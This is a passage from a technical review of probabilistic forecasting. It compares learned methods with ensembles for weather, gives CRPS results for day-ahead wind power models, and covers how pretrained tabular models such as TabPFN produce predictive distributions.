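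Methods that learn from past errors did best for the first two days, and for temperature up to five days. After that, the ensemble did better, because its runs spread apart when a situation is hard to predict, which a single forecast cannot show. Bülte and colleagues did not correct the ensemble's own biases, which favours the learned methods. They found that EasyUQ and the network had the PIT histograms closest to flat, while the ensemble's forecasts were slightly too narrow.

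### Wind power

Assuming a normal shape matters much more for wind power, which cannot go below zero or above capacity. Bruninx and colleagues trained day-ahead models on 2021 to 2023 data for the nine Belgian offshore wind farms and tested them on 2024 data. Two of the models, a Gaussian process and a boosted tree model, predict a normal distribution whose variance depends on the case. The other two assume no shape. They are quantile boosting with a conformal correction and a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into plausible outcomes and takes its quantiles from 50 draws. The table gives the CRPS as a percentage of capacity, averaged over the farms, and sorts the hours by forecast wind speed.

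| Forecast wind | Gaussian process | Boosted normal distribution | Quantile boosting, corrected | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too light for the turbines to run | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| In between | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Strong enough for full power | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| All hours | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

In light wind, the boosted normal distribution scored twice as badly as quantile boosting, because a symmetric curve around a forecast near zero puts probability on negative power. Between light wind and full power, where actual power can fall on either side of the forecast, the gap was 3%. Adapting the variance to each case therefore does not make the normal distribution fit well near a physical limit. Coverage was worst for all four models in light wind and at full power.

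The diffusion model was the most accurate, but only slightly ahead of quantile boosting. It took 0.3 seconds per forecast, about 5,000 times as long as quantile boosting, which hardly matters for a forecast made once a day. It also needed tuning, since with its default settings it scored 1.8% on the training data but 6.0% on the test data. As with electricity prices, better inputs improved the forecasts more than a better distribution did. Combining weather forecasts from five models cut the diffusion model's average absolute error by 17% compared with using one.

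### Pretrained models

TabPFN and TabICL are models pretrained for tabular data. The user supplies past cases as examples, and the model returns a predictive distribution for a new case without being trained on those examples. TabPFN returns the distribution as a histogram, and the second version of TabICL returns it as a set of quantiles. Benchmarks have mostly measured the error of these models' mean predictions, so there is less evidence about their quantiles than about their point forecasts.

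Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned TabPFN on a range of scores and tested each version on all of them. Training on the evaluation score did not reliably give the best result on that score. In the family of scores that contains the CRPS, a version trained on a score that penalises large errors less was among the best on every member. Forecasters should therefore choose the training loss for a quantile model on held-out data, as they would other settings, even though the true quantiles minimise the expected pinball loss.

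In the simulations described earlier, intervals from the pretrained time series model TimesFM-3 did better than classical Gaussian intervals, but their coverage was still a few percentage points too high.
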